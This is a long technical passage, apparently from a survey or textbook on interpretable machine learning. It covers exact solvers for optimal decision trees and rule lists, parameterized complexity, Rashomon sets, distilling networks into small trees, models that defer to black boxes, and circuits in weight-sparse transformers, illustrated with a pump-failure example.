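The hardness proofs for rule sets, small trees and sparse linear models use tables specially built from a graph or a covering problem. Real pump records don't arise that way, so the proofs may have little bearing on practice. Also, an engineer who wants a tree of depth three doesn't need an algorithm that works at every depth. For any fixed depth, even trying every tree takes polynomial time, although the exponent is large. Exact solvers return a model together with a proof that no permitted model is better. Their results so far strongly support the view that the hardness proofs matter little in practice for trees of depth three, but offer it little support from about depth five.

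### Branch and bound on 100 pumps

Suppose a table lists 100 pumps, of which 48 failed, with three readings each. To balance accuracy against size, the engineer looks for the tree that minimizes

(fraction of pumps misclassified) + λ · (number of leaves)

With λ = 0.05, a leaf counts as much as five errors, so a tree gets one penalty point for each error and five for each leaf. A single leaf that always predicts "no failure" makes 48 errors and gets 5 + 48 = 53 points. A tree that splits on "leaking?" and then, for pumps that don't leak, on "hot?" has three leaves and makes two errors, so it gets 15 + 2 = 17 points.

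Branch and bound tries to prove that nothing beats 17 without building all the other trees. The subtree for any group of pumps is either a single leaf, which costs 5 points plus one for each pump with the less common label, or it has at least two leaves and costs at least 10, even if it makes no errors. The smaller of these numbers is a lower bound for the group. Adding the bounds for the two sides of a question gives a lower bound for every tree that begins with that question:

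| First question | "Yes" group | "No" group | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking? | 20 failed, 0 sound | 28 failed, 52 sound | 5 + 10 = 15 |
| Hot? | 38 failed, 2 sound | 10 failed, 50 sound | 7 + 10 = 17 |
| Noisy? | 30 failed, 20 sound | 18 failed, 32 sound | 10 + 10 = 20 |

No tree that begins with "noisy" can score below 20, so the algorithm discards them all without evaluating any. If the table had 20 readings, this one comparison would eliminate about 38 million trees with three full levels of questions. Trees that begin with "hot" can at best equal 17, so the algorithm discards them too.

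That leaves "leaking", where the search continues among the 80 pumps that don't leak. Splitting them by "hot" gives 30 pumps, two of them sound (7 points), and 50 sound pumps (5 points). Splitting them by "noisy" leaves at least five pumps of each label on each side, which adds at least 20 points. The best total is therefore 5 + 7 + 5 = 17, and the tree is optimal.

In *Branches* (2024), Chaouki, Read and Bifet call this the purification bound, because it assumes that one more question could sort the group perfectly. *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (2019) tightens it by looking for pumps with identical readings but different labels, since every tree must misclassify some of them. Many solvers also store the result for each group, as the dynamic program for finding the smallest tree does.

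### Trees on real tables

Chaouki and colleagues tested their solver, also called Branches, on 22 yes/no encodings of 11 standard datasets, with a limit of five minutes on a laptop. It proved a tree optimal in 14 cases. GOSDT, the successor to the 2019 solver, did so in 12, and STreeD, a depth-first solver with a depth limit of 20, did so in 10. On one encoding of a mushroom dataset, Branches found the best tree, which has only three questions, but ran out of time before proving it optimal. STreeD proved optimality in 11 seconds.

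Most real measurements are numeric, and a temperature with 1,000 distinct values can be split in 999 places. Many solvers therefore consider only a few thresholds chosen beforehand. Even so, *Optimal Classification Trees for Continuous Feature Data Using Dynamic Programming with Branch-and-Bound* (Brita, van der Linden and Demirović, 2025) reports that most of the best exact methods do not scale beyond depth three.

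The newest comparison, by van der Linden, van den Bos and Demirović (2026), in *Search Strategies for Optimal Classification and Regression Trees*, allows every threshold. Their solver, CODT, had eight processor cores, 32 GB of memory and 15 minutes for each run. At depth three it proved optimality on all 16 classification datasets, in 36 seconds or less. At depth four they list finishing times for only seven, and beyond that almost every run timed out, whatever the search strategy. Five of the datasets show how uneven the times are:

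| Dataset | Records | Features | Distinct feature values | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raisin | 900 | 7 | 6,289 | under 1 s | 259 s |
| Wilt | 4,839 | 5 | 22,599 | under 1 s | 16 s |
| Page | 5,473 | 10 | 9,082 | 1 s | 727 s |
| Bean | 13,611 | 16 | 211,966 | 12 s | over 15 min |
| Skin | 245,057 | 3 | 765 | 4 s | 230 s |

Neither the number of records nor the number of possible thresholds reliably predicts how long a search takes. Raisin has fewer than 1,000 records but took longer than Skin at depth four. Wilt has more than three times as many possible thresholds as Raisin but took a sixteenth of the time. In the worst case, a depth-three search on Wilt would involve about 9 × 10^13 groups of records, but CODT finished in under a second.

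Much of this speed comes from how the solver handles the last two levels of the tree. Once it has chosen the first question of a two-level subtree, it finds the best second question for each side with one pass per feature through the sorted records. For trees of depth two, this method reduced the average running time by 99.7 percent.

These experiments set λ to zero, which makes the purification bound useless because, without a penalty on leaves, the lower bound for every group is zero. CODT relies instead on the similarity of neighbouring thresholds. Suppose the best tree so far makes 50 errors, and the best tree that starts by splitting temperature at 70 degrees makes 60. If moving the threshold makes fewer than ten pumps change sides, it can't remove ten errors, so the solver can skip all the thresholds in that range.

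GOSDT ran out of memory on every dataset at depth three, and Branches did so even at depth two. The test put both algorithms at a disadvantage because they need a separate yes/no column for every threshold and were designed for problems with a penalty on size. But a user with numerical data and no preselected thresholds would face the same difficulty.

Finding a good tree is often much easier than proving it is the best. CA-ConTree, a solver that searches outward from the greedy tree, found good trees early in the runs at depth five and beyond. It proved none of them optimal, not even on a dataset of 1,372 banknotes that CODT solves at depth three in milliseconds.

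*Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) presents SPLIT, a method that saves time by giving up the proof that its tree is optimal. For a tree of depth five, SPLIT tries every combination of questions for the first two levels and completes each candidate greedily. It then replaces the greedy parts of the best candidate with optimal subtrees. On a bike rental dataset, GOSDT took about 1,000 seconds and SPLIT about 10. A simpler version, LicketySPLIT, took about one second, and its worst-case running time is polynomial.

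Greedy tree growing fails on the XOR of two valves, but SPLIT can find it because it tries each valve as the first split, and the greedy step can then identify the other. SPLIT has no such advantage on the XOR of four readings with balanced inputs, because even after two correct splits, neither remaining reading predicts the outcome on its own.

The accuracy gain from exact search over greedy growing depends on the comparison. Babbar and colleagues cite earlier work that found an average gap of one or two percentage points, and up to ten on some datasets. Brita and colleagues report a 5 percent improvement in test accuracy. For trees that can defer to a black box, Schwartz, Berton and van Erven (*Partially Interpretable Decision Trees*, 2026) found that exact and greedy methods were within 0.60 percentage points of each other on average over 15 datasets.

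### Rule lists and integer scores

CORELS, a solver by Angelino, Rudin and colleagues, applies branch and bound to rule lists, with a penalty for each rule. The rules apply in order, so once the first few are fixed, no later rule can change the predictions for the records they cover. The errors on those records, plus the penalty for the rules so far, therefore give a basic lower bound on the penalized error of every list that begins the same way. On criminal records of about 7,000 people from Broward County, Florida, CORELS found a certified optimal list of three rules within minutes. The list predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that courts use. The user has to supply the candidate rules, and a long list of candidates can exhaust the computer's memory.

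Hospitals often use scores that add up a few small whole numbers, such as two points for one symptom and minus one for another. If a score uses 5 of 20 features, with non-zero whole-number weights from −5 to 5, there are about 1.6 billion possible scores. With 100 features to choose from, there are about 7.5 trillion. Ustun and Rudin's RiskSLIM minimizes a smooth measure of error called the logistic loss, plus a penalty for each feature used.

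The logistic loss is convex, so a plane tangent to it at one point lies below it everywhere else. RiskSLIM combines several of these planes into a lower bound and finds the integer weights that minimize this bound plus the penalty. It then adds a new tangent plane at those weights and repeats until the bound meets the best score found. Each new plane takes one pass through the records, so the number of records has little effect on the running time. The number of features has a much larger effect because the solver still has to choose a subset of them. A later program, FasterRisk, is usually much faster but doesn't prove that its answer is optimal. It searches for good sparse weights without requiring integers, then scales and rounds them.

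### What the certificate covers

A certificate of optimality applies only to the training data and the models the user allowed. If the solver may split temperature only at 70 or 80 degrees, its proof doesn't rule out a better tree that splits at 74. Babbar and colleagues choose their thresholds using a larger reference model and acknowledge that this can exclude the best tree for the original numerical data.

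Hu, Chen and Allen (2026), in *Recursive Pricing and Incumbent Subtree Column Generation for Solving Optimal Classification Trees*, present a solver that picks its candidate thresholds from the places where the labels change. They prove that this never excludes the best question directly above the leaves, but it can exclude the best tree when that tree needs one of the missing thresholds higher up. The solver's optimality certificates therefore hold only for the reduced set of thresholds.

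The engineer can also use a certificate to decide when to stop looking. If the optimal tree of depth three misclassifies 20 percent of her records, no tree of that depth with those thresholds does better on them. If a greedy algorithm had produced a tree with the same error rate, she would not know whether a better one exists.

### Parameters that must be small together

Parameterized complexity studies what makes one table harder than another by measuring the running time against some property k of the input as well as its size N. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if an algorithm solves it in time f(k) times a polynomial in N. The function f may be exponential, but the polynomial's exponent can't depend on k. With N = 1,000 and k = 10, 2^k · N is about a million steps, while N^k is 10^30.

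In 2021 Ordyniak and Szeider studied how hard it is to find the smallest tree that fits a table perfectly. They considered the size or depth of the tree, the domain size (the largest number of values any feature takes) and the maximum difference (the largest number of features in which two examples with different labels differ). The problem is fixed-parameter tractable when all three are parameters. *Learning Small Decision Trees with Few Outliers* (2025) reports that Ordyniak and Szeider also proved the problem W[1]-hard when size or depth is the only parameter, even with yes/no features, which rules out fixed-parameter tractability under a standard assumption.

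The alarm tables from the section on rule lists show why the maximum difference matters. There, a small tree corresponds to a few alarms that together cover all the failed pumps. Suppose the failed pumps set off up to ten alarms each. The sound pump set off none, so the maximum difference is ten. A cover must include at least one alarm from every failed pump, so a search can pick any failed pump and try each of its alarms. For each choice, it then picks a pump that is still uncovered and does the same. This finds a cover of four alarms, if one exists, after at most 10^4 combinations. Trying every set of four out of 1,000 alarms would take about 4 × 10^10.

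A small maximum difference isn't enough either. If every failed pump set off exactly two alarms, the alarms are the vertices of a graph and the failed pumps are its edges. Finding the smallest cover is then the vertex cover problem, which is NP-hard. In general tables, the smallest tree sometimes also uses features that aren't needed to tell the labels apart but make the tree shorter, so the full algorithm has to search for those too.

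Later work removed one of the three conditions and found others that help. TU Wien's *Explainable AI and Interpretable Machine Learning* (2025) lists a 2023 result that doesn't require a small domain size, so the features can be measurements with any number of values. A 2024 algorithm works when the table has low rank-width, which roughly means the pattern linking records to feature values has a simple structure. Another 2024 paper extends fixed-parameter tractability from trees to rule sets, rule lists and ensembles.

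These results suit a log of rare alarms better than a typical table of measurements. If a table has 20 balanced readings, two pumps can easily differ in most of them, so the maximum difference is close to the number of features. Noisy records are also hard to fit perfectly. *Learning Small Decision Trees with Few Outliers* therefore studies trees that are allowed to misclassify a few examples, which can make the smallest tree much smaller. These results do not explain why CODT solves Wilt much faster than Raisin.

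### Many good models

Semenova, Rudin and Parr give a different reason for optimism about simple models. They study the Rashomon set, the set of all models whose error is within some tolerance of the best model's. They argue that if this set is large, it probably contains a simple model. In one version of the argument, they assume that every complex model has a simple model within a certain distance of it. If the Rashomon set contains a complex model and every model within that distance of it, then it also contains a simple one.

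Semenova, Rudin and colleagues connect large Rashomon sets with noise. Random label flips shrink the differences between models' error rates, just as they shrink the differences between groups' recorded failure rates. Suppose one model is wrong on 2 percent of pumps and a simpler one on 6 percent. If 30 percent of the labels are flipped, their measured error rates are 30.8 and 32.4 percent. With a tolerance of two points, the simpler model now belongs to the Rashomon set. It still makes three times as many mistakes about the pumps' actual condition, which matters if the noise comes from bad record-keeping. The researchers also describe an indirect effect. Noisy data make complex models overfit, so analysts choose simpler model classes, in which a larger share of the models is good.

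Noise alone doesn't guarantee a simple model. If the labels are the parity of ten readings under uniform inputs, again with 30 percent of them flipped, the parity is wrong on 30 percent of records, but every tree of depth nine or less is wrong on half. The assumption about nearby simple models therefore fails in this case. Schwartz and colleagues are more sceptical in general and hold that small trees and rule lists cannot express complicated relations.

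Most of the evidence that accurate simple models exist comes from results on particular datasets, such as the three-rule list for Broward County. Semenova, Rudin and Parr suggest a quick check of whether several very different learning methods reach about the same accuracy on a table. If they do, the Rashomon set is probably large and a search for a simple model is more likely to succeed.

Counting near-optimal trees is weaker evidence. On a dataset of home-equity loans, Babbar and colleagues' fast method returned 542 trees of depth at most five, of which 528 were within the chosen tolerance of the best such tree. This shows that many small trees are about equally good, but not that any of them is as good as a larger model. Some of the trees may also be the same model in different forms. The tree that splits on "leaking?" and then "hot?" makes the same predictions as the one that splits in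 the opposite order. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025) note in *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* that such duplicates can make up a significant fraction of the Rashomon set.

Even if a simple accurate model exists, the existence argument doesn't provide an algorithm for finding it, and Semenova, Rudin and Parr themselves point out that finding optimal simple models is generally NP-hard. There can be many good models that still make up a tiny share of the candidates. With 100 yes/no readings, there are about 4 × 10^61 trees with five full levels of questions, so random guessing would fail even if 10^15 of them were good. In the worst case, noise can also make the search much harder, as it does for "and" rules.

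Babbar and colleagues offer some evidence that real datasets are easier than this. In the near-optimal trees they examined, the questions near the leaves were mostly the ones a greedy method would choose, so a program needs to search thoroughly only near the top. This pattern may not hold for other datasets, and it fails for the XOR of four readings.

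## Simple models that imitate a trained model

Exact solvers look for a simple model that fits recorded data. If the firm already has a neural network that predicts failures accurately, the engineer can instead look for a small tree that gives the same answers as the network. She can run the network on any combination of readings, and its answers contain no recording errors. But there may be no small tree that behaves like the network, or no fast way to find one, or the tree she finds may match the network on too few pumps.

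A tree that closely matches the network can be more or less accurate than the network. If the network misclassifies 5 percent of pumps and the tree's predictions differ from the network's on 3 percent, the tree misclassifies between 2 and 8 percent.

### Whether a small copy exists

In *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024) study only whether a simple tree that approximates a target exists, not how to find one. Each branching point in the tree uses a yes/no question from a base class, which is a collection of simple questions such as "is the temperature above t?" for every value of t. The tree's complexity is its depth, the largest number of questions on any path, and its error is the probability that its output differs from the target's.

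If the base class has finite VC dimension, every target falls into exactly one of three cases:

- **Not approximable.** For some distribution of inputs, trees of any size have an error that stays above some fixed level.
- **Approximable at unlimited depth.** Every distribution and every ε > 0 has a tree with error at most ε, but no formula in ε limits the depth for all distributions, even if it has to hold only for small enough ε.
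- **Constant depth.** A single number limits the depth needed for every distribution and every ε.

If the VC dimension is finite, no target requires trees that get steadily deeper as ε shrinks, at a rate such as log(1/ε) or 1/ε. If the VC dimension is infinite, the depth in the third case grows at most like log(1/ε), and Bressan and colleagues leave open whether the depth can grow at all.

Suppose a decision tree imitates a network that predicts pump failure from temperature and vibration, and the network predicts failure whenever the pair of values lies outside a certain circle. If the tree tests only temperature, it must give the same answer for two equally hot pumps, even if one lies inside the circle and the other outside. On a distribution where those two pumps are the only inputs and are equally likely, the tree disagrees with the network half the time.

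If each question may instead use any straight line, trees can approximate the disc under every distribution, but no fixed depth is enough for all of them. For example, 102,300 pumps could be spaced around the circle, alternately just inside and just outside it. A tree of depth 10 has at most 1,023 questions. Each line cuts the ring of pumps in at most two places, so the tree's answer changes at most 2,046 times around the ring. Between changes, the tree misclassifies every other pump, so it classifies at most 51 percent of them correctly. The same argument applies to deeper trees if there are more pumps on the ring.

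The depth becomes constant if no pump falls in a thin band just outside the circle. If the band is 10 percent as wide as the radius, an octagon can separate the two groups, and a tree can test the octagon's eight sides one after another. A 1 percent band requires a polygon with 23 sides, and a 0.1 percent band requires one with 71.

### From 51 percent to any accuracy

Bressan and colleagues prove that a weak guarantee is enough for a target to have trees of constant depth for every distribution and every accuracy. The guarantee is that, for some depth d and some γ > 0, every distribution has a tree of depth d that matches the target with probability at least 1/2 + γ. This is weak because a tree with no questions can always reach probability 1/2.

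The proof uses a form of boosting. It considers a game in which one player picks an input from a finite set and the other picks a tree of depth d. The second player wins if the tree gives the right output for the input. No matter how the first player randomizes, there is a tree that is right with probability at least 1/2 + γ. Von Neumann's minimax theorem then implies that the second player can randomize over trees and win with at least this probability on every input.

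With enough trees drawn at random in this way, the majority vote is right on every input in the set. The number of trees needed would normally grow with the number of inputs, but a fixed number r is enough because the VC dimension is finite. Attaching the trees to one another's leaves, as in the XOR construction for small trees, gives a single tree of depth rd whose leaves record the majority vote.

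To cover a whole distribution, we can draw the finite set from it at random. If the set is large enough, every tree of depth rd has an error on the set within ε of its error on the distribution. The combined tree makes no errors on the set, so its error on the distribution is at most ε. A smaller ε requires a larger set, but the depth stays the same because r and d don't depend on the size of the set.

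If the weak guarantee does not hold, then for each depth there is a distribution on which all trees of that depth fail. Mixing these distributions with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on gives a single distribution for which no limit on depth is sufficient. The disc without a band is a target of this kind.

### What the constant hides

The constant depends on the target and the base class, and it can be far too large for a readable tree. For base classes of any VC dimension, Bressan and colleagues give an explicit limit on the depth:

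(d / 2γ²) · ln(1 / 2ε)

With d = 3, γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, this is about 590 questions. The constant rd doesn't grow as ε shrinks, but the proof bounds r only in terms of a quantity that can be exponential in the VC dimension of the depth-d trees.

The theorem gives no information when the number of yes/no readings is fixed. A tree over 20 readings, for example, never needs more than 20 questions, so every target has constant depth. Even the XOR of all 20 readings does, although its tree has about a million leaves. The theorem is more informative for measurements with unlimited possible values, because constant depth then rules out some targets.

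The right tree can also depend on ε, even when its depth doesn't. Suppose the network flags only pumps that have run for 0 hours, and each permitted question has the form "has the pump run for between 1 and n hours?" for some n. A single question is always enough, but the right n depends on ε and on how long the firm's pumps usually run.

### Finding the copy

Bressan and colleagues explicitly do not consider the computation needed to find these trees. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) defines PAC-distillation, a version of PAC learning for this task. The learner receives the entire trained model, such as a network's weights, and random unlabelled inputs. It must output a simple model that disagrees with the trained one on at most a fraction ε of inputs. PAC-distillation is never harder than PAC learning, because the learner can label the inputs itself by running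 the trained model.

Imitating a trained model can greatly reduce the data needed. Boix-Adserà proves that if a countable class of simple models can copy every model in a countable source class to any accuracy, about ln(1/δ)/ε random inputs are enough, however large the two classes are. In the running-hours example, the engineer can draw 29 pumps and set n to the longest running time among them. Her question then gives the wrong answer only for pumps that have run longer, and with 95 percent probability these make up at most 10 percent of all pumps. When no arbitrarily good copy exists and the learner must find the best available one, the number of inputs needed can be much larger, and for some classes no finite number is enough.

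The theorem about data doesn't provide a fast algorithm. Queries make trees faster to learn under uniform inputs, but they aren't known to help under arbitrary distributions. In that setting, finding a tree close to the smallest size is NP-hard even when the learner can see the whole target, so having the complete trained model doesn't remove the difficulty in general.

A real network may behave like a small tree on the pumps that exist but unpredictably on combinations that never occur, so queries about those combinations can mislead the learner. The 2022 lower bound by Koch, Strassle and Tan covers this situation. Under its assumption, even a learner with full access to the network can't run in polynomial time when ε is small.

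Boix-Adserà avoids these obstacles by assuming that the network has the linear representation property, which concerns its activations, the internal numbers it produces when run on an input. The property requires that, for every path in the hidden tree, some weighted sum of activations equals 1 when an input follows that path and 0 otherwise. If the tree begins with "hot?" and then "serviced?", one such sum must compute "hot and not serviced". A learner can therefore test candidate paths individually, by checking whether a weighted sum with moderate weights reproduces each one, instead of guessing the whole tree at once.

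Under this assumption, and with uniform inputs, Boix-Adserà's algorithm recovers a tree the same size as the hidden tree in time polynomial in the number of features, the tree's size, the number of activations, and limits on the magnitudes of the weights and activations. For arbitrary distributions, the time is polynomial in 2^r instead of the tree's size, where r is the tree's depth. The value of 2^r is only 16 for a tree of depth 4, but about 10^12 for a rule list with 40 questions. In experiments, the method extracted trees from deep networks that had been trained to compute trees, but a network trained on ordinary data may contain no small tree.

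### Rule lists that defer

If no small model matches the network on every input, a simple model can answer some inputs itself and defer the rest to the network. *Hybrid Predictive Models* (Wang and Lin, 2021) proposed a framework for such combinations. *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji, 2024) describes a gate that sends each input to either the simple model or the opaque model. Coverage is the share of inputs that the simple model answers. On those inputs, the simple model replaces the network instead of imitating it, so it describes the combined model's decisions exactly and should be judged by its accuracy.

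Frost, Lipton and colleagues (2024), in *Partially Interpretable Models with Guarantees on Coverage and Accuracy*, use a rule list that leaves any record its rules don't cover to the black box. Their algorithm repeatedly adds the rule with the lowest proportion of mistakes among the records it newly covers, ignoring rules that would cover too few, until the list reaches a chosen coverage. If some list of k rules covers a fraction c of the records and is wrong on a fraction b of those, then with suitable settings the algorithm finds a list of at most 4k rules with coverage at least c/2 and a mistake rate of at most 4b on the records it covers. For example, if four rules could cover 60 percent of pumps with 2 percent mistakes, the algorithm finds at most 16 rules that cover at least 30 percent with at most 8 percent mistakes.

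The proof rewrites the best list as k rules that never overlap. Until the algorithm reaches coverage c/2, at least half of the records that the best list covers remain. Rules that would each newly cover less than a fraction c/(4k) of all records account for at most a quarter of the best list's records, so the larger rules cover at least a quarter. Even if all the best list's mistakes fell within that quarter, the larger rules' combined mistake rate would be at most 4b. At least one of them therefore has a mistake rate of at most 4b, and the algorithm picks a rule at least as good. Each chosen rule covers at least a fraction c/(4k) of the records, which limits the length of the list.

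A rewritten rule may need to combine up to k of the original rules to exclude the records that earlier rules cover, and the algorithm has to search all such combinations. With k = 4 and one-condition rules, there are about 100,000 combinations for 20 readings and 66 million for 100. Achieving the guarantee therefore takes polynomial time only when k is fixed, and each of the 4k rules may be longer than the originals.

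Frost and colleagues tested rules with at most three conditions on 13 datasets. The combined models were on average 0.2 percentage points less accurate than the black boxes alone. The loss was small partly because they chose the longest list of rules that raised the error on validation data by at most half a percentage point. Coverage, which is more informative, averaged 68.6 percent but ranged from 12.4 percent on a heart disease dataset to 99.9 percent on a dataset of criminal records.

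If only predicted failures need an explanation, every rule in the list can predict failure, which turns the list into a rule set.

### Trees that defer

Schwartz and colleagues apply the same idea to trees by allowing some leaves to defer to the black box. They add a penalty λ to the error count for each deferred record. Suppose 100 pumps reach a leaf, the more common label is wrong for 20 of them, and the black box is wrong for 4. With λ = 0.1, the total for deferring is 4 + 10 = 14, which is less than 20, so the leaf defers. With λ = 0.2, the total is 24, so the leaf predicts the more common label.

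The comparison covers three algorithms for building decision trees whose leaves can defer. PI-Branches extends the exact solver Branches to allow deferral. CART-and-convert grows a tree with CART, a standard greedy method, and then decides which leaves should defer. PI-CART is also greedy but takes deferral into account when it chooses each question.

With a penalty for each deferral, converting a finished tree is easy because each leaf can be decided separately. If the user instead sets a minimum coverage, the total number of deferrals is limited, so the leaves must be decided together. This is a knapsack problem, which is NP-hard in general, but the weights here are numbers of records, so dynamic programming solves it in time roughly proportional to the number of leaves times the number of records. Across 13 datasets, the exact solution improved the average score by less than 0.3 points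 over the penalty rule.

The main comparison scores each method by its best accuracy at each level of coverage, averaged over all levels. Schwartz and colleagues ran CART-and-convert with two splitting criteria, which makes four procedures in total. The procedures' average scores over the 15 real datasets differ by at most 0.60 percentage points, the gap mentioned earlier. On individual small datasets the gaps reached 10.9 points, but no method was consistently best. The averages leave out two large datasets on which exact search ran out of memory, and three artificial parity-like problems on which greedy splitting is known to fail. On one of these artificial problems, PI-Branches scored 72.5 and CART-and-convert scored at most 54.3.

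A theorem partly explains the similar averages. Suppose the black box has the same error rate in every region, and the greedy tree is as accurate as the best tree that never defers. Let r be that tree's error rate, and let z be the black box's error rate plus λ, the cost of deferring one record. The converted tree costs at most r if it never defers and at most z if it always does. In any tree, a leaf that predicts the more common label is wrong at most half the time. Deferring can therefore reduce the cost of a leaf by at most a factor of 2z, so even the best possible tree costs at least 2zr when z is below one half. The gap is largest at z = r, where it equals

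r(1 − 2r)

The theorem allows a gap of at most 12.5 percentage points, which occurs when r is 25 percent. When r is 5 percent, it allows 4.5 points. Both are much larger than the observed average of 0.60 points, so the theorem doesn't fully account for the result.

The theorem also suggests when a smarter method of growing trees should help. Schwartz and colleagues constructed data in which one yes/no feature does not help predict the label but separates the half of the inputs on which the black box is always right from the half on which it is no better than chance. Ordinary CART chooses splits that help predict the label, so it has no basis for splitting on this feature. PI-CART and PI-Branches can use the feature to defer to the black box only where it is right, and both clearly outperformed CART-and-convert on these data. They showed no such advantage on the real datasets.

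A final test involved identifying 200 bird species from photographs. One neural network estimated 112 readable properties, such as bill colour, and a tree of depth 8 used them either to name the species or to defer to a second network that worked directly from the pixels. The tree classified 57 percent of the images itself, and the combination was as accurate as a standard model that feeds the estimated properties into a small neural network. Because that comparison model isn't the pixel network, the result doesn't show whether using the tree for 57 percent of images lowers accuracy relative to the pixel network alone. The tree's explanations also depend on estimated properties, which can be wrong. A path can include a black bill when the bird doesn't have one, and the tree doesn't explain how the first network reached that estimate.

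## Neural networks with sparse weights or sparse features

A decision tree that imitates a network, or passes some inputs to one, leaves the network unexplained. Some researchers instead try to make the network itself readable. They train it with few connections, express its internal activity on each input as a sum of a few features, or search a trained network for the small part that produces one behaviour. The evidence that these methods work comes from experiments, and most of the theorems concern worst cases that the experiments don't test.

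### Fitting a very small network

In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a neural network with two hidden units and one output unit can fit a table, when every unit is a linear threshold, the simplest kind. Their proof starts from the same colouring problem used to prove hardness for two-rule sets, in which each vertex must be given one of two colours so that no listed set of vertices has only one colour.

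The table has one feature per vertex. The row of all 0s is positive, a row with a single 1 is negative, and a row with 1s for exactly the members of a listed set is positive. Suppose the output unit is an "and". Given a valid colouring of n vertices, the first hidden unit uses weight −1 for red vertices, weight n for blue ones and a cutoff of −1/2. The second unit swaps the weights of the two colours. Every single-vertex row falls below the cutoff of one unit. The row for a set with both colours exceeds both cutoffs, because one weight of n outweighs up to n − 1 weights of −1.

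Conversely, if such a network fits the table, we can colour each vertex by a hidden unit that rejects its row. Both units accept the row of 0s, so their cutoffs are at most 0. If a unit rejects several single-vertex rows, its weight for each of those vertices is below its cutoff and so is negative. The sum of these weights is then also below the cutoff, so the unit rejects the row that combines the vertices, and they can't form a listed set.

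The argument depends heavily on the output unit being an "and". With an "or" instead, two hidden units fit every such table without any colouring, since one can accept rows with no 1s and the other can accept rows with at least two. Blum and Rivest add a few rows that force the output unit to behave as an "and". Their theorem applies only to learners that must output a network of exactly this size, not to learners that may train a larger one.

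But larger networks don't solve the problem in general. One linear threshold can compute any "and" rule, and another can compute the "or" of the results, so a network with one hidden unit per rule can represent any rule set. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz proved conditionally that rule sets are hard to learn, even when the learner may output any kind of model, so their result also applies to these networks.

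Learning can be easier when the target network is guaranteed to have few connections. Suppose the target has one hidden layer, and each hidden unit depends on at most k binary features. Each unit's output is then a weighted sum of products of at most k features, so the network's output is the sign of a polynomial of degree at most k. For fixed k, linear programming can fit that polynomial in polynomial time, however many hidden units the target has. With 100 features and k = 3, however, the learner must fit 166,751 coefficients, so it outputs a model too large for a person to read, even though the target's connections are sparse.

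With more layers, having few connections is no longer enough to make a network easy to learn. Two hidden thresholds and an output threshold compute the XOR of two features with six connections, so nine such blocks compute the parity of ten features with 54 connections. This network would fit on a page, but if some labels are wrong, finding its ten features is the noisy sparse parity problem, which researchers believe is computationally hard.

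### Transformers with few non-zero weights

None of these theorems covers training a sparse network on ordinary text or code. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, to predict the next token, or piece of text, in Python code. After every training step they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. They began with all weights in use and gradually reduced the number they kept, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero.

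To measure interpretability, they wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they searched for a small circuit, meaning a part of the network that still performs the task well when every other node (a single neuron or an equally small component) is frozen at its average activation. When sparse and dense models had equal overall prediction loss, the sparse models' circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections.

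The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention component, which moves information between positions in the text, uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string.

Another circuit counts how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list wrongly. The full model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. These errors are better evidence for the explanation than circuit size is, because the researchers had not used them to find it.

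Training networks with sparse weights takes a lot of compute. For a fixed total number of weights, making more of them zero gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Widening the model while holding the number of non-zero weights fixed gives smaller circuits and better predictions, but Gao and colleagues could not keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still lists this limit as unsolved.

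The sparse models also needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, partly because graphics chips get most of their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered non-zero weights break up the blocks. On one widely used chip, the H100, the units that multiply blocks perform about 989 trillion operations per second, and the rest of the chip performs about 60 trillion. The training method also computes gradients for every weight, including those it then sets to zero. No one has proved that sparse training must take this much computation, though Gao and colleagues argue that scattered sparsity can never match the hardware efficiency of dense networks.

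Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with linear maps that translate between their activations. When they changed the quotation-type signal in a sparse model and translated that change to the dense model, the dense model switched its quotation mark. They call these results preliminary.

### Do the circuits describe the model?

A circuit that gives the right answers may not be the one the full model uses. In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the main experiment on three English tasks. Sparse models had clearly smaller circuits on two tasks and a weaker, less consistent advantage on the third.

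He then searched for a circuit that outputs "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name, which makes no sense as English. The search found one with about 30 nodes and over 95 percent accuracy. Choosing the correct pronoun took about ten nodes, so the real task was easier, but the search had still produced a behaviour the model had no reason to learn.

A second test used prompts such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". During the search, the two names always had different genders, so a circuit could get the right answer either by matching the pronoun to the first name or by picking the opposite gender to the second name. The full model was right on 81 percent of prompts in which both names had the same gender, so it couldn't have been relying on the second method. Yet many of the 77 searches that reached the target loss produced circuits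 that were almost always wrong on these prompts. Drori attributes this to the search method and draws no conclusion about sparse training itself.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, test individual weights without choosing a task. They remove one weight, see where in a body of text the predictions change, and have a language model write a short program that identifies those places. The places the program identifies must account for at least 75 percent of the weight's effect and the remaining places for at most 25 percent, and this must also hold on new text. By this test, 15 percent of the non-zero weights they sampled in OpenAI's sparse model were interpretable, as were 9.6 percent in a second sparse model, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 percent in two dense models. Sparse training therefore makes a large difference,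 but most of the non-zero weights still have no short description of when they matter.

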